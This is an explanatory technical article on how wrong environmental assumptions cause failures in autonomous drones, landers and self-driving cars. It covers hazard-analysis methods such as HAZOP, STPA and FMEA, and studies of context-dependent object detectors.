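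The design assumed that the ground had plenty of visible texture and was flat. Assuming flat ground simplified the calculation, as NASA explained in 2021 before a flight over uneven terrain. If the software treats all the ground as equally far away, it can attribute every movement in the image to the helicopter's motion.

Suppose the helicopter moves sideways at 1 metre per second, 12 metres above where the software assumes the ground is. A feature directly below should shift by 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 radians per second. A feature on a ridge 2 metres above that level is 10 metres away, so it shifts by 0.1 radians per second. The software multiplies that by 12 and gets 1.2 metres per second, an error of 20%. When the ground is higher on one side than on the other, features on the two sides shift at different rates. The software can mistake the difference for a turn and send the helicopter off course.

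The software gets wrong information from slopes and almost none from bare sand. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, named bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". He said this was the most likely of several scenarios that the available data allowed. The investigators had no flight recorder or eyewitnesses and could study the wreckage only in photographs.

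NASA's engineers knew about both assumptions. They had designed Ingenuity for up to five flights in 30 days over flat, pebbly ground, and it flew for almost three years. Four weeks before the crash, it crossed the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand it had flown over, according to NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Continuing to fly was a reasonable risk because the aircraft was experimental, it had long outlived its planned mission, and nobody was nearby to be hurt, but the same decision would be harder to defend for a delivery drone over a town.

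### Outdated assumptions and the chance to stop

The scanning plane and lander cases fit the wider pattern closely, because each design depends on an assumption about the surroundings and has no suitable response when that assumption is false. The crane case fits if Amazon relied on its map and ground crews to keep the route clear, which the evidence suggests but does not prove. Ingenuity fits only in part, because its software lacked evidence rather than misinterpreting it.

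In the three flight cases, the assumption was probably sound when somebody last checked it. It went out of date within about an hour in Tolleson, over the two years between ispace's design review and its landing, and over Ingenuity's 72 flights. Uber's assumption that people cross at crosswalks was wrong from the first day of testing. An assumption that can go out of date needs a set trigger for rechecking it, such as a change of route, a new landing site or a certain number of hours.

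The machines differ most in what they can do once something seems wrong. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, and a car can usually brake, at some risk from the traffic behind. An MK30 can't stop in winged flight, but it can switch to vertical flight, look for a clear spot and land. Amazon calls this a safe contingent landing, and the drone in Waco made one after hitting the cable. Each response depends on the machine detecting a problem, and nothing in the factual reports indicates that the first drone in Tolleson did so before it struck the crane.

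Ingenuity had no such option once it lost its velocity estimate, because it needed that estimate to land safely. The lunar lander could slow almost to a hover, but only while its fuel lasted. At 1 metre per second, the remaining 5 kilometres would have taken 83 minutes. A fall from that height in lunar gravity ends at about

√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 metres per second,

or more than 450 km/h. The University of York's guidance for vehicles that leave their operational design domain, to detect the fact and reach a safe state, presupposes that a safe state is within reach. During a final descent to the Moon it may not be, so engineers have to find the wrong assumption before the descent begins. For its next missions, ispace said it would widen the range of its landing simulations.

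## Listing the assumptions and searching for the ones left out

Engineers can look for wrong assumptions before a machine goes into service. The work has four steps:

1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD) by its attributes.
2. Write down, for each processing stage, what must be true of the environment for that stage to work.
3. Search for assumptions missing from the list.
4. Give each assumption an owner, evidence and a way to notice when it fails.

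The example used here is "pedestrians cross at crosswalks", one of the assumptions behind the Tempe crash.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
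| Known | Area 1: an adult uses a crosswalk, and the car stops in every test | Area 2: an adult crosses midblock, and tests show that the car doesn't slow down |
| Unknown | Area 4: someone crosses on stilts, which nobody has considered, but the car would stop | Area 3: someone pushes a bicycle across midblock, and nobody has considered that the label may keep changing |

An unknown scenario becomes known once developers write it down and test it. If it is unsafe, they can change the design to make it safe or exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD). They must also monitor the system in service and show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

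Some people in a company can know about a scenario that others don't. Uber's operators had encountered jaywalkers, but the software had no goal to assign to them. Such knowledge doesn't affect the design or the tests until the developers add it to their list.

Standards like this one can matter legally even though they are not laws. Nolte and colleagues point out that product-compliance laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art. Depending on the regulation, that can mean standards, research, industry best practice or a combination of them.

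### Describing the domain and what each stage needs

An ODD entry such as "urban roads, any lighting" describes where the car drives but not what people do there. For the crosswalk example, useful attributes include the distance between crosswalks, medians where people can stand, parked vehicles, and the bus stops and shop entrances that give people a reason to cross. The description should also cover the people, including how fast they move and what they carry or push.

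Developers can then combine the attributes systematically. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines them with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) pairs traffic scenarios with vehicle behaviours because harm depends on both. For example, a person crossing midblock is in danger if the car keeps its speed, but braking hard may endanger the driver behind. Working through the combinations systematically covers those a team might otherwise skip as uninteresting, but only for attributes already on the list.

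The definition of a hazard can also contain an assumption. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, calculated accident risk separately for fast and slow driving, at intersections and between them. They counted a situation as hazardous only if it required braking, and identified such situations in recordings of human drivers by decelerations of at least 2 m/s². This assumption, which they stated openly, leaves out any hazard that the human driver steered around or never noticed.

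In the second step, developers go through the processing stages in order. The table shows this for a hypothetical car that combines features of Autoware's and Uber's designs.

| Stage | What must be true | Where the assumption is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Nothing hides a person who is about to enter the road | Position and range of the sensors |
| Filtering | A person waiting beside the road gets the right label | Rule that deletes unknown objects off the mapped lanes |
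| Classification | People in the road look like people on crosswalks | Training images |
| Tracking | An object keeps its label | Rule that discards the history of a relabelled object |
| Prediction | Pedestrians enter the road only at mapped crosswalks | Goals assigned to pedestrians |
| Planning | The car has to yield to pedestrians only at crosswalks | Yielding rule |
| Human backup | The operator is watching the road | Staffing and supervision |

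The assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks affects classification, prediction and planning, and each stage needs its own fix. Listing assumptions by stage shows where those fixes are needed, which a single entry for the assumption would not.

Some assumptions are numbers. IEEE 2846 is a standard on the assumptions about other road users that developers put into safety models, such as how hard another car might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. Small differences in these numbers can matter a great deal, for example when a person stands 3 metres from the path of a car travelling at 25 mph, which needs about 9 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s².

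- If she walks at 1.5 metres per second, she reaches the car's path in 2 seconds. The car covers about 22 metres in that time, so it can wait until she sets off and still stop.
- If she runs at 4 metres per second, she gets there in 0.75 seconds. The car covers only about 8.4 metres, so a car that would meet her there can't stop in time.

This ignores the delay before the brakes take full effect, and that delay makes both cases worse. A planner that assumes nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second would not slow down in advance. One that allows for running would have to slow down near anybody standing close to the road, which passengers would notice. Developers trade safety against speed when they choose this number, so they should record their reason for it.

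### Varying the assumption with guide words

Guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method best known from the chemical industry. A leader and a team of five or six analysts usually carry it out, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). The team applies a word such as "no" or "more" to one element of the design at a time to identify a possible deviation, then works out what could cause it and what would follow.

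Suppose the existing tests for the crosswalk assumption use an empty crosswalk, an adult carrying nothing who walks across when the signal allows, and the same adult running. The table applies six guide words to five attributes of the crossing.

| Attribute | Guide word | Deviation | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | No | Nobody is at the crosswalk | No |
| Actor | More | A group crosses, with one person far behind | Yes |
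| Actor | Reverse | A police officer on foot directs the car | Yes |
| Actor | Other than | The person uses a wheelchair | Yes |
| Place | No | There is no crosswalk nearby | Yes |
| Place | Reverse | The person sets off from the median, not the kerb | Yes |
| Place | Other than | The person steps out between parked vehicles | Yes |
| Motion | No | The person stands still in the lane | Yes |
| Motion | More | The person runs | No |
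| Motion | Reverse | The person turns back halfway | Yes |
| Motion | Other than | The person walks along the lane, not across it | Yes |
| Motion | Early | The person sets off before the signal changes | Yes |
| Motion | Late | The person is still crossing when the car's light turns green | Yes |
| Posture | No | The person has fallen and is lying in the lane | Yes |
| Posture | Other than | The person bends down to pick something up | Yes |
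| Carried object | No | The person's hands are empty | No |
| Carried object | More | The person carries a mattress that hides most of their body | Yes |
| Carried object | Reverse | The object carries the person, who is riding a scooter | Yes |
| Carried object | Other than | The person pushes a bicycle | Yes |
| Carried object | Early | A pushchair enters the lane before the person does | Yes |
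| Carried object | Late | A dog on a long lead follows the person | Yes |

Eighteen of the 21 rows yield new tests. The table omits nine of the 30 possible combinations, such as "more" applied to posture, because they made little sense or repeated a row.

The team can trace each new row through the processing stages on paper before any test drive. The label for a person pushing a bicycle may switch between pedestrian and bicycle, which would also break the tracking assumption. Lidar points from someone lying in the lane are close to the road surface, so the filter that removes the ground may delete them.

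Guide words change one thing at a time, but Herzberg's crossing combined three of these rows: no crosswalk nearby, a start from the median and a pushed bicycle. The 18 new deviations form 153 pairs and 816 triples. Some are impossible, such as standing still while turning back, but far too many remain to stage them all on a test track.

The quality of the table also depends on the people who fill it in. "Other than" covers everything in principle, but in practice the team lists only the deviations it thinks of. A team can also write down the right deviation and still miss how it would affect the software.

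### Searching the control loops with STPA

All the rows in the guide-word table describe the pedestrian, so none of them would reveal that Uber's one-second braking delay relied on an attentive operator. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, is better suited to finding such dependencies. The analyst first names the accidents to prevent and draws a diagram of the control structure, showing which people and components control which others and what feedback they get. The next task is to find control actions that could be unsafe, which Sulaman and colleagues group into four types. Applied to braking for a person who crosses midblock, they are:

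- **Not provided:** the car doesn't brake, because the software predicts that the person will stay on the median.
- **Unsafe when provided:** the car brakes hard for someone who is only waiting, with a truck close behind.
- **Too early or too late:** the car brakes only once the person is in its lane.
- **Stopped too early or applied too long:** the car releases the brakes when the person disappears behind a van.

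The analyst then works out how each action could happen, including cases where no part fails. The planner's model of the pedestrian's intentions may be wrong, or the planner may not act because its designers expected the operator to. The operator is another controller in the diagram, so the analyst also has to ask what would make the operator brake late.

The search also covers conflicts between rules, like the one behind Waymo's school bus failure. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives this kind of non-obvious interaction as a reason for using STPA alongside older methods. Waymo was already using STPA five years before its cars began driving around school buses, so the method does not guarantee that such conflicts will be found.

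STPA also takes a lot of work. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes an analysis of a fully automated vehicle at the German supplier Continental that identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the effort the method requires, rather than its value, limits its use.

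### How much different methods and teams find

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component can fail and works out the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to combinations of causes. At the University of Stuttgart, each of three groups of seven students used all three methods, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

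| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Students using STPA found about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA, but they also took longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they don't show how much the lists overlapped. Only one group tried each combination of method and system, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The result favours STPA for beginners working on small systems and is weak evidence about professional teams.

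Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and then brakes. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Thirteen were the same, leaving 30 distinct hazards, so either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of them. But a different person carried out each analysis, so the differences may come from the analysts as much as from the methods.

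One row of their FMEA table covers errors in detecting objects. It lists the cause as a software defect or a failure of the detection devices, and its risk score of 18 out of a possible 125 is among the lowest in the table. The listed causes don't include sensors that work correctly but encounter something they were not designed for, such as the side of a crossing trailer. The researchers had deliberately assumed a simple detection system, but the row still shows how an analysis organized around failing parts can miss the kind of case that killed the driver at Williston.

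Teams that use the same method also find different hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two contractors competing for the same British defence contract. Both used HAZOP, checklists and past experience, and worked from the same user requirements. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

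The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards exist, by the method biologists use to count animals they have tagged and released:

estimated total = hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2 ÷ hazards found by both.

Halfway through, this gives 45 × 33 ÷ 22 ≈ 68. The teams had found 56 between them, so about 12 were still missing. By the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, so the estimate was about 47, one more than the 46 they had found.

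The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the easy ones and miss the same hard ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. For example, two teams that both take it for granted that pedestrians use crosswalks would produce similar lists, and the formula would wrongly indicate that those lists were nearly complete.

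Accident reports provide an outside check on the teams. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

These studies are small, and hazard counts depend partly on wording. For example, one defence contractor listed stress, poor training and poor manuals separately, while the other wrote "human error". But the limited overlap at the halfway point and between FMEA and STPA suggests that a second analysis by different people using a different method is worth the effort. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) also discusses combining methods for automatic emergency braking.

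### Whether designers can find their own blind spots

The obvious people to list the prediction software's assumptions would be the engineers who designed it without giving pedestrians a goal of crossing midblock. If midblock crossing never occurred to them during design, it may not occur to them when they write the list. Guide words and diagrams don't fully solve this, because the analysts still choose what to apply them to. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that the control structure in STPA varies with the perspective of whoever draws it.

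Analysts can use one assumption to dismiss the hazards that would expose another. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022) cites a study in which students looking for security threats used most of the assumptions they wrote down to either justify or eliminate a threat. In the crosswalk example, someone could write "pedestrians obey the signs" and remove several rows of the guide-word table. A reviewer should therefore check the deleted rows as well as the remaining ones.

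Outside reviewers are one remedy. Haugen and Rausand's course material for *Risk Assessment* recommends that a HAZOP leader be independent. An outside reviewer helps most if they have a different background, since someone from another robotaxi company may have learned the same habits. The interviews in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) suggest that companies often don't consult widely even among their own staff. Engineers did most of the hazard analysis, and one team typically left out a designer "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

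Operators see what people do on the road every day. Their reports are easy to collect, but operators tend to report what surprises them and may find a jaywalker too ordinary to mention. Asking them directly where people cross would work better than waiting for incident reports. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), which deals with bias in organizations rather than driving, similarly recommends giving people who know a process a central role from the start. It adds that the effect of the number and mix of analysts still needs study.

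Crash records contain events that designers might dismiss as unlikely. National figures, for example, show that most pedestrian deaths in the US happen between intersections. Designers also have reason to look at the ordinary crashes in such records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes occur without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

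People who work in a place know things about it that national figures leave out. A bus driver or school crossing guard can explain where people cross and why, and a site manager knows which day the crane arrives. They can describe a hazard before it causes a crash or appears in an incident report.

Any of these four sources could have exposed the crosswalk assumption, but they would have been much less useful for finding the assumption that an object keeps its label. Crash records of human drivers contain no cases of that assumption failing, and finding the fault takes someone who understands the tracking code. The blind-spot objection is therefore a reason to add people to the analysis but keep the designers.

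Language models are a newer source of outside review. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes a case study at the chip company Qualcomm in which they helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios for automatic emergency braking than manual methods did. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on cases from 3,000 industrial hazard analyses. The models usually identified the people at risk, but they often left out important details of the scenario, and none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for explaining how the hazardous event would arise in the given situation.

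The models were also poor at rating risk. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, they rated 41% of the hazards that needed special safety measures as needing none, compared with 15% without that request. All these cases concerned one fault, a car that accelerates unintentionally, so they don't test whether a model can think of an unexpected obstacle. On this evidence, a language model can suggest rows for a guide-word table but should not decide which rows to delete.

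### An owner, evidence and a sign of failure

A list of assumptions is of little use if nobody has to act on it, so the fourth step is to turn each entry into a record. The example below covers the crosswalk assumption, written as it might have been before the Tempe crash.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pedestrians enter the road only at mapped crosswalks |
| Stages affected | Classification, prediction, planning |
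| Owner | A named engineer in charge of path prediction |
| Evidence for | Traffic rules and signs |
| Evidence against | Operators' encounters, the path-like median, national crash figures |
| Decision | Reject; the software must be able to predict a crossing anywhere |
| Sign of failure | Any object, whatever its label, that moves across a lane more than 10 metres from a mapped crosswalk |
| Check again | After a new route, a map change or a change to prediction |

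Weak assumptions are often easiest to spot in the evidence field. A traffic rule, for example, is weak evidence of where people will cross, because it only describes what they should do. Suppose an observer spends an afternoon watching 200 crossings on the route and counts 60 away from a crosswalk. That count refutes the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks. Counting none would support the assumption less strongly, because people may cross elsewhere at night or after a concert.

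The sign that an assumption has failed must not depend on that assumption. A search of the driving logs for "pedestrian away from crosswalk" would have missed Herzberg, whom the software never labelled as a pedestrian. The table therefore gives the sign as any object that moves across a lane. A search for that will also return cars leaving driveways, and someone will have to sort through them.

The record should also include existing safeguards. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* warns that analysts who don't know about them may propose measures that are already in place. Listing a safeguard isn't enough, though, because relying on it is another assumption. "The operator will brake" needs its own owner and evidence, such as regular checks of the video from inside the cars.

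These records can feed into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. UL 4600 is a standard for assessing such arguments for autonomous vehicles. *When and How Severely* (2026) includes a small example about noisy sensors. The example starts with the goal that the planner's behaviour stays within set limits in each scenario, then lists the strategy for showing this, the evidence and the assumptions. This layout lets a reviewer see which claims would fail if an assumption were false.

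Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence against a development assumption should trigger a new risk assessment if the developers have underestimated the danger to other road users, and that in severe cases the company should ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. The engineer responsible for the crosswalk assumption usually can't ground the fleet alone, so the record should also name the person who can.

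## Checking whether a trained detector relies on where things usually are

A neural network stores what it has learned about where pedestrians stand across millions of numerical weights, so engineers can't look it up in the code. They have to change where an object appears and check whether the network still detects it.

### How a network learns where things belong

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on labelled images. Certain objects tend to appear with certain backgrounds in those images, so a network that uses the background to guess the object makes fewer errors.

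Suppose a training set contains 1,000 blurred upright shapes (all numbers invented). Half are on crosswalks, where 80% of them are people, and half are elsewhere on the road, where only 2% are people. If a network uses only the shapes, the best it can do is assign each one a 41% probability of being a person. If it also uses the crosswalk markings, it can assign 80% or 2% depending on location. This reduces the usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, from an average of about 0.68 to 0.30. The network has then learned a prior about where people appear, of the kind that Bayes' rule combines with sensor evidence, even though nobody wrote one into it.

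An object's surroundings can easily affect how a detector labels it, because many detectors classify a rectangular region that contains background as well as the object, and their internal features also draw on pixels outside the rectangle. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) demonstrated this by altering the pixels around a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra, while keeping the visible part of the cat the same. Blanking out everything outside the rectangle did not change the label. When they also blanked out the background inside it, the label became "cat", and when they then put random noise outside the rectangle, it became "dog".

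### Four tests and their controls

| Test | What changes | Example | What else could cause a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | The object's position | A pedestrian pasted between two crosswalks | Sharp edges around the pasted figure |
| Background | The surroundings | The same pedestrian in front of a hedge | Lower contrast with the background |
| Pose | The object's orientation | A person lying in the lane | A smaller visible outline |
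| Withheld category | The training data | A network trained without wheelchairs, then tested on them | Unlabelled wheelchairs left in the training images, which teach the network to ignore them |

Each test needs an ordinary version, prepared the same way, for comparison. If testers paste a pedestrian midblock, they should also paste her onto a crosswalk, at the same size and in the same light, so that both images contain pasted edges. If they withhold wheelchairs from a network's training set, they should compare it with a second copy trained with wheelchairs included. Photographs of a real person in both places avoid editing artifacts but take longer to collect.

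### A worked comparison

Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians on crosswalks, and the team wants to know if the rate falls to 90% midblock. With different people in the two sets of images, the number needed in each set is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. Here n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431 images per set.

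Testing the detector on the same people midblock and on the crosswalk requires fewer people than using a different group in each place, because only pairs with different results affect the comparison. If the detector misses 6% of people only midblock and 1% only on the crosswalk, the team needs about 7.84 × 0.07 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 220 pairs. Each pair must show a different person and scene, so consecutive frames of one recording don't count as separate pairs.

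Suppose the 220 pairs give this result:

| | Detected midblock | Missed midblock |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on the crosswalk | 196 | 13 |
| Missed on the crosswalk | 2 | 9 |

If place made no difference, the 15 pairs with different results should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time, so the detector probably relies on place. The fall in its detection rate from 95% to 90% means it misses twice as many people, 22 instead of 11.

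A team that runs many tests needs stronger evidence for each finding. If it tested all 18 new deviations from the guide-word table, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, it would have about a 60% chance of at least one false finding, assuming the tests were independent. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving models in simulation, applies the Holm correction to matched episodes to address this problem. With 18 tests, the correction requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.3%. The result above would not meet that threshold, and the team would need roughly 410 pairs.

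### The experiments of 2018

Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions, one of the strongest detectors of the time missed the elephant or called it a chair. Its detections of other objects also changed, and it stopped detecting a cup and a book.

The researchers then measured these side effects by pasting objects at closely spaced positions in 29 images. On average, 20.6% of the positions disturbed the detection of the original objects, judged by a fairly loose standard. The figure fell to 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Neither figure is the rate at which the detector missed the pasted object. The researchers acknowledged that the artificial edges may explain part of the effect.

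Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from fixed wildlife cameras instead of pasting. They trained networks on pictures from 10 locations, then tested them at those locations and at 9 new ones in the same region, with a similar mix of species.

| Task | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal, whole image | 19.1% wrong | 41.0% wrong |
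| Naming the animal, image cropped to the animal | 8.1% wrong | 19.6% wrong |
| Finding and naming the animal, single frames | 77.1 average precision | 70.2 average precision |
| Finding and naming the animal, best frame of a sequence | 84.8 average precision | 84.1 average precision |

Average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100, combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Naming errors more than doubled at new locations even with most of the background cropped out. Lighting and camera angle also differed between locations, so the background can't explain the whole gap. Doubling the number of images from each training location raised accuracy at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%. The detector's small gap nearly vanished when it could use the clearest of several frames, which is encouraging for vehicles because their sensors capture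 most objects more than once.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how pose affects an image classifier, using computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. The classifier's accuracy was 83% from common viewpoints. In random poses, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. The random poses included upside-down and very distant objects, so this result greatly overstates how often a car would encounter the problem. But tilting an object about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier had recognized could be enough to change the answer.

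They also tried to fix the problem by retraining a network on unusual poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned new poses of the particular objects it was retrained on, and it still depended on familiar poses for the others. A team that retrains a detector on its known failures therefore needs to leave some objects out of the retraining and use them in the next test.

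### Detectors and vision-language models since 2025

Newer detectors still depend on context. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including recent designs, on everyday photographs altered in controlled ways. Moving an object within its own image did little harm, but rotating it nearly doubled misses. A different natural background increased misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, and reduced false alarms by 33% to 61%.

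The detector with the largest rise in misses kept 89% of its average precision. Both results are possible when misses start out rare. If a detector originally missed, say, 5% of objects, a 227% rise would bring that to about 16%, and it would still find about 88% as many objects as before. A team that reports only average precision could easily overlook the rise in misses.

The extra misses seemed to occur more often because the detectors proposed no usable candidate at the object's position than because their confidence was low. If so, lowering a confidence threshold such as Autoware's 0.35 would recover few of the missing objects. Detection was best on backgrounds with a moderate statistical association with the object and got worse as the association became stronger or weaker, so an object is not always easiest to detect in its most typical setting.

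Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a text prompt describes, which should help with unusual objects. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested them on 179 street photographs, each with one labelled object such as a toy on the road. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 25 of these objects, while a conventional detector missed 142. But at the low confidence threshold used, Grounding DINO produced 1,888 false detections, more than ten per image. With the prompt "obstacle on the street", it missed 61 objects.

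The researchers also used an image generator to paint objects at random positions on the road. The misses clustered in particular areas, even when the object was always a robot, and these areas differed between scenes, prompts and detectors. Because all the positions were on the road, this dependence on place is different from an assumption about crosswalks, and local lighting or texture could be the cause. A test with the object at one fixed position can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

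Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also affected. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four of these models whether particular objects were present in 50 images. On ordinary questions, the models' F1 scores, which fall when a model misses objects or reports absent ones, were between 96 and 100 out of 100. When asked about unexpected objects that were present and expected ones that were absent, the models scored around 60 on the same images. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the new objects may have made some questions harder for other reasons, such as size.

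On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. The models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions raised its score to 82.8, mostly because it got better at rejecting objects that were absent. The share of out-of-place objects it recognized rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, and missing such objects is the dangerous error for a vehicle.

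### Anomaly scores and what a benchmark leaves out

An anomaly score estimates how poorly a pixel or lidar point fits the categories a network knows. The simplest version is one minus the highest category probability. If the network gives a pixel 55% for road, 30% for pavement and 15% for car, the score is 0.45. If it gives another pixel 99% for road, the score is 0.01. The software flags every pixel or point that scores above a chosen threshold.

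*OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, a benchmark of unexpected objects in street scenes. This basic score reaches an average precision of 40.3 there, and a 2023 method reaches 70.6. On the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8. When its method catches 95% of the anomalous pixels on that track, it also wrongly flags 2.89% of the ordinary ones.

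A rate of 2.89% may be high for a vehicle. It comes to about 58,000 pixels in a two-megapixel frame, and if they form separate patches, the car could brake for many of them. The benchmark also sets the threshold using labelled anomalies, which a car on a new road doesn't have. Scores for whole objects tend to be worse. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object-level F1 score of 69.8 for the established method Mask2Anomaly on the benchmark's road obstacles.

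The choice of measure can hide a serious weakness in a detector. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) published lidar recordings of roads with unexpected objects. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one standard method has an AUROC of 90.9 on this data, which means that a random anomalous point gets a higher score than a random ordinary point about 91% of the time. The method's average precision is only 6.9, because anomalous points are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them.

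Benchmarks also contain assumptions about where obstacles appear. *DriveOSS* (2026) counts an object outside its 19 known categories as an anomaly only if it is on or immediately beside the drivable surface. Its annotators give permanent off-road fixtures, such as benches, a different label, and the evaluation excludes them. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) presents a method that searches only the road surface. The method does well where obstacles lie on the road but worse on a dataset that includes anomalies on sidewalks and in the sky. Such a search could miss a cable hanging across a lane.

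These definitions don't count a familiar object in an unfamiliar place as an anomaly. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that anomalies in one widely used dataset are anything outside 19 standard street categories, and pedestrians are one of the 19. A detector could have a perfect anomaly score and still miss a person crossing midblock, so the transplant test is still necessary.

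### Driving models that take in the whole scene

End-to-end models can learn to link a familiar object with a manoeuvre, and then fail to act when that object is absent. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven research models on 100 pairs of routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a change such as an unfamiliar obstacle or a car parked at an odd angle. The table gives the share of routes completed successfully by four stronger models and by a rule-based driver that receives exact information from the simulator.

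| Driver | Ordinary routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based driver | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based driver's result shows that nearly all the changed routes were passable. TransFuser++ hit large obstacles that it had failed to detect, even though they were plainly visible in its lidar data. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so it can't miss any. Yet its combined score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around blocked stretches of road.

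The models' scores fell much less, by an average of 7.2%, when the models only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and none of the seven models is a commercial robotaxi system, so the percentages don't apply to cars in service.

Good scores on recorded drives are weak evidence of safe driving. A common test compares a model's planned path with the path the human driver took, but *LaWanle* (2026) points out that this test rewards a model for merely continuing the car's current motion. The paper also cites simulated collision tests in which the model's steering and braking determined what happened next. Two research models crashed in 89% and 93% of those runs.

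Some newer driving models also write out their reasoning, but testers need to measure the planned path as well as read the explanation. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed an object from the scene. The written reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always match the new reasoning.

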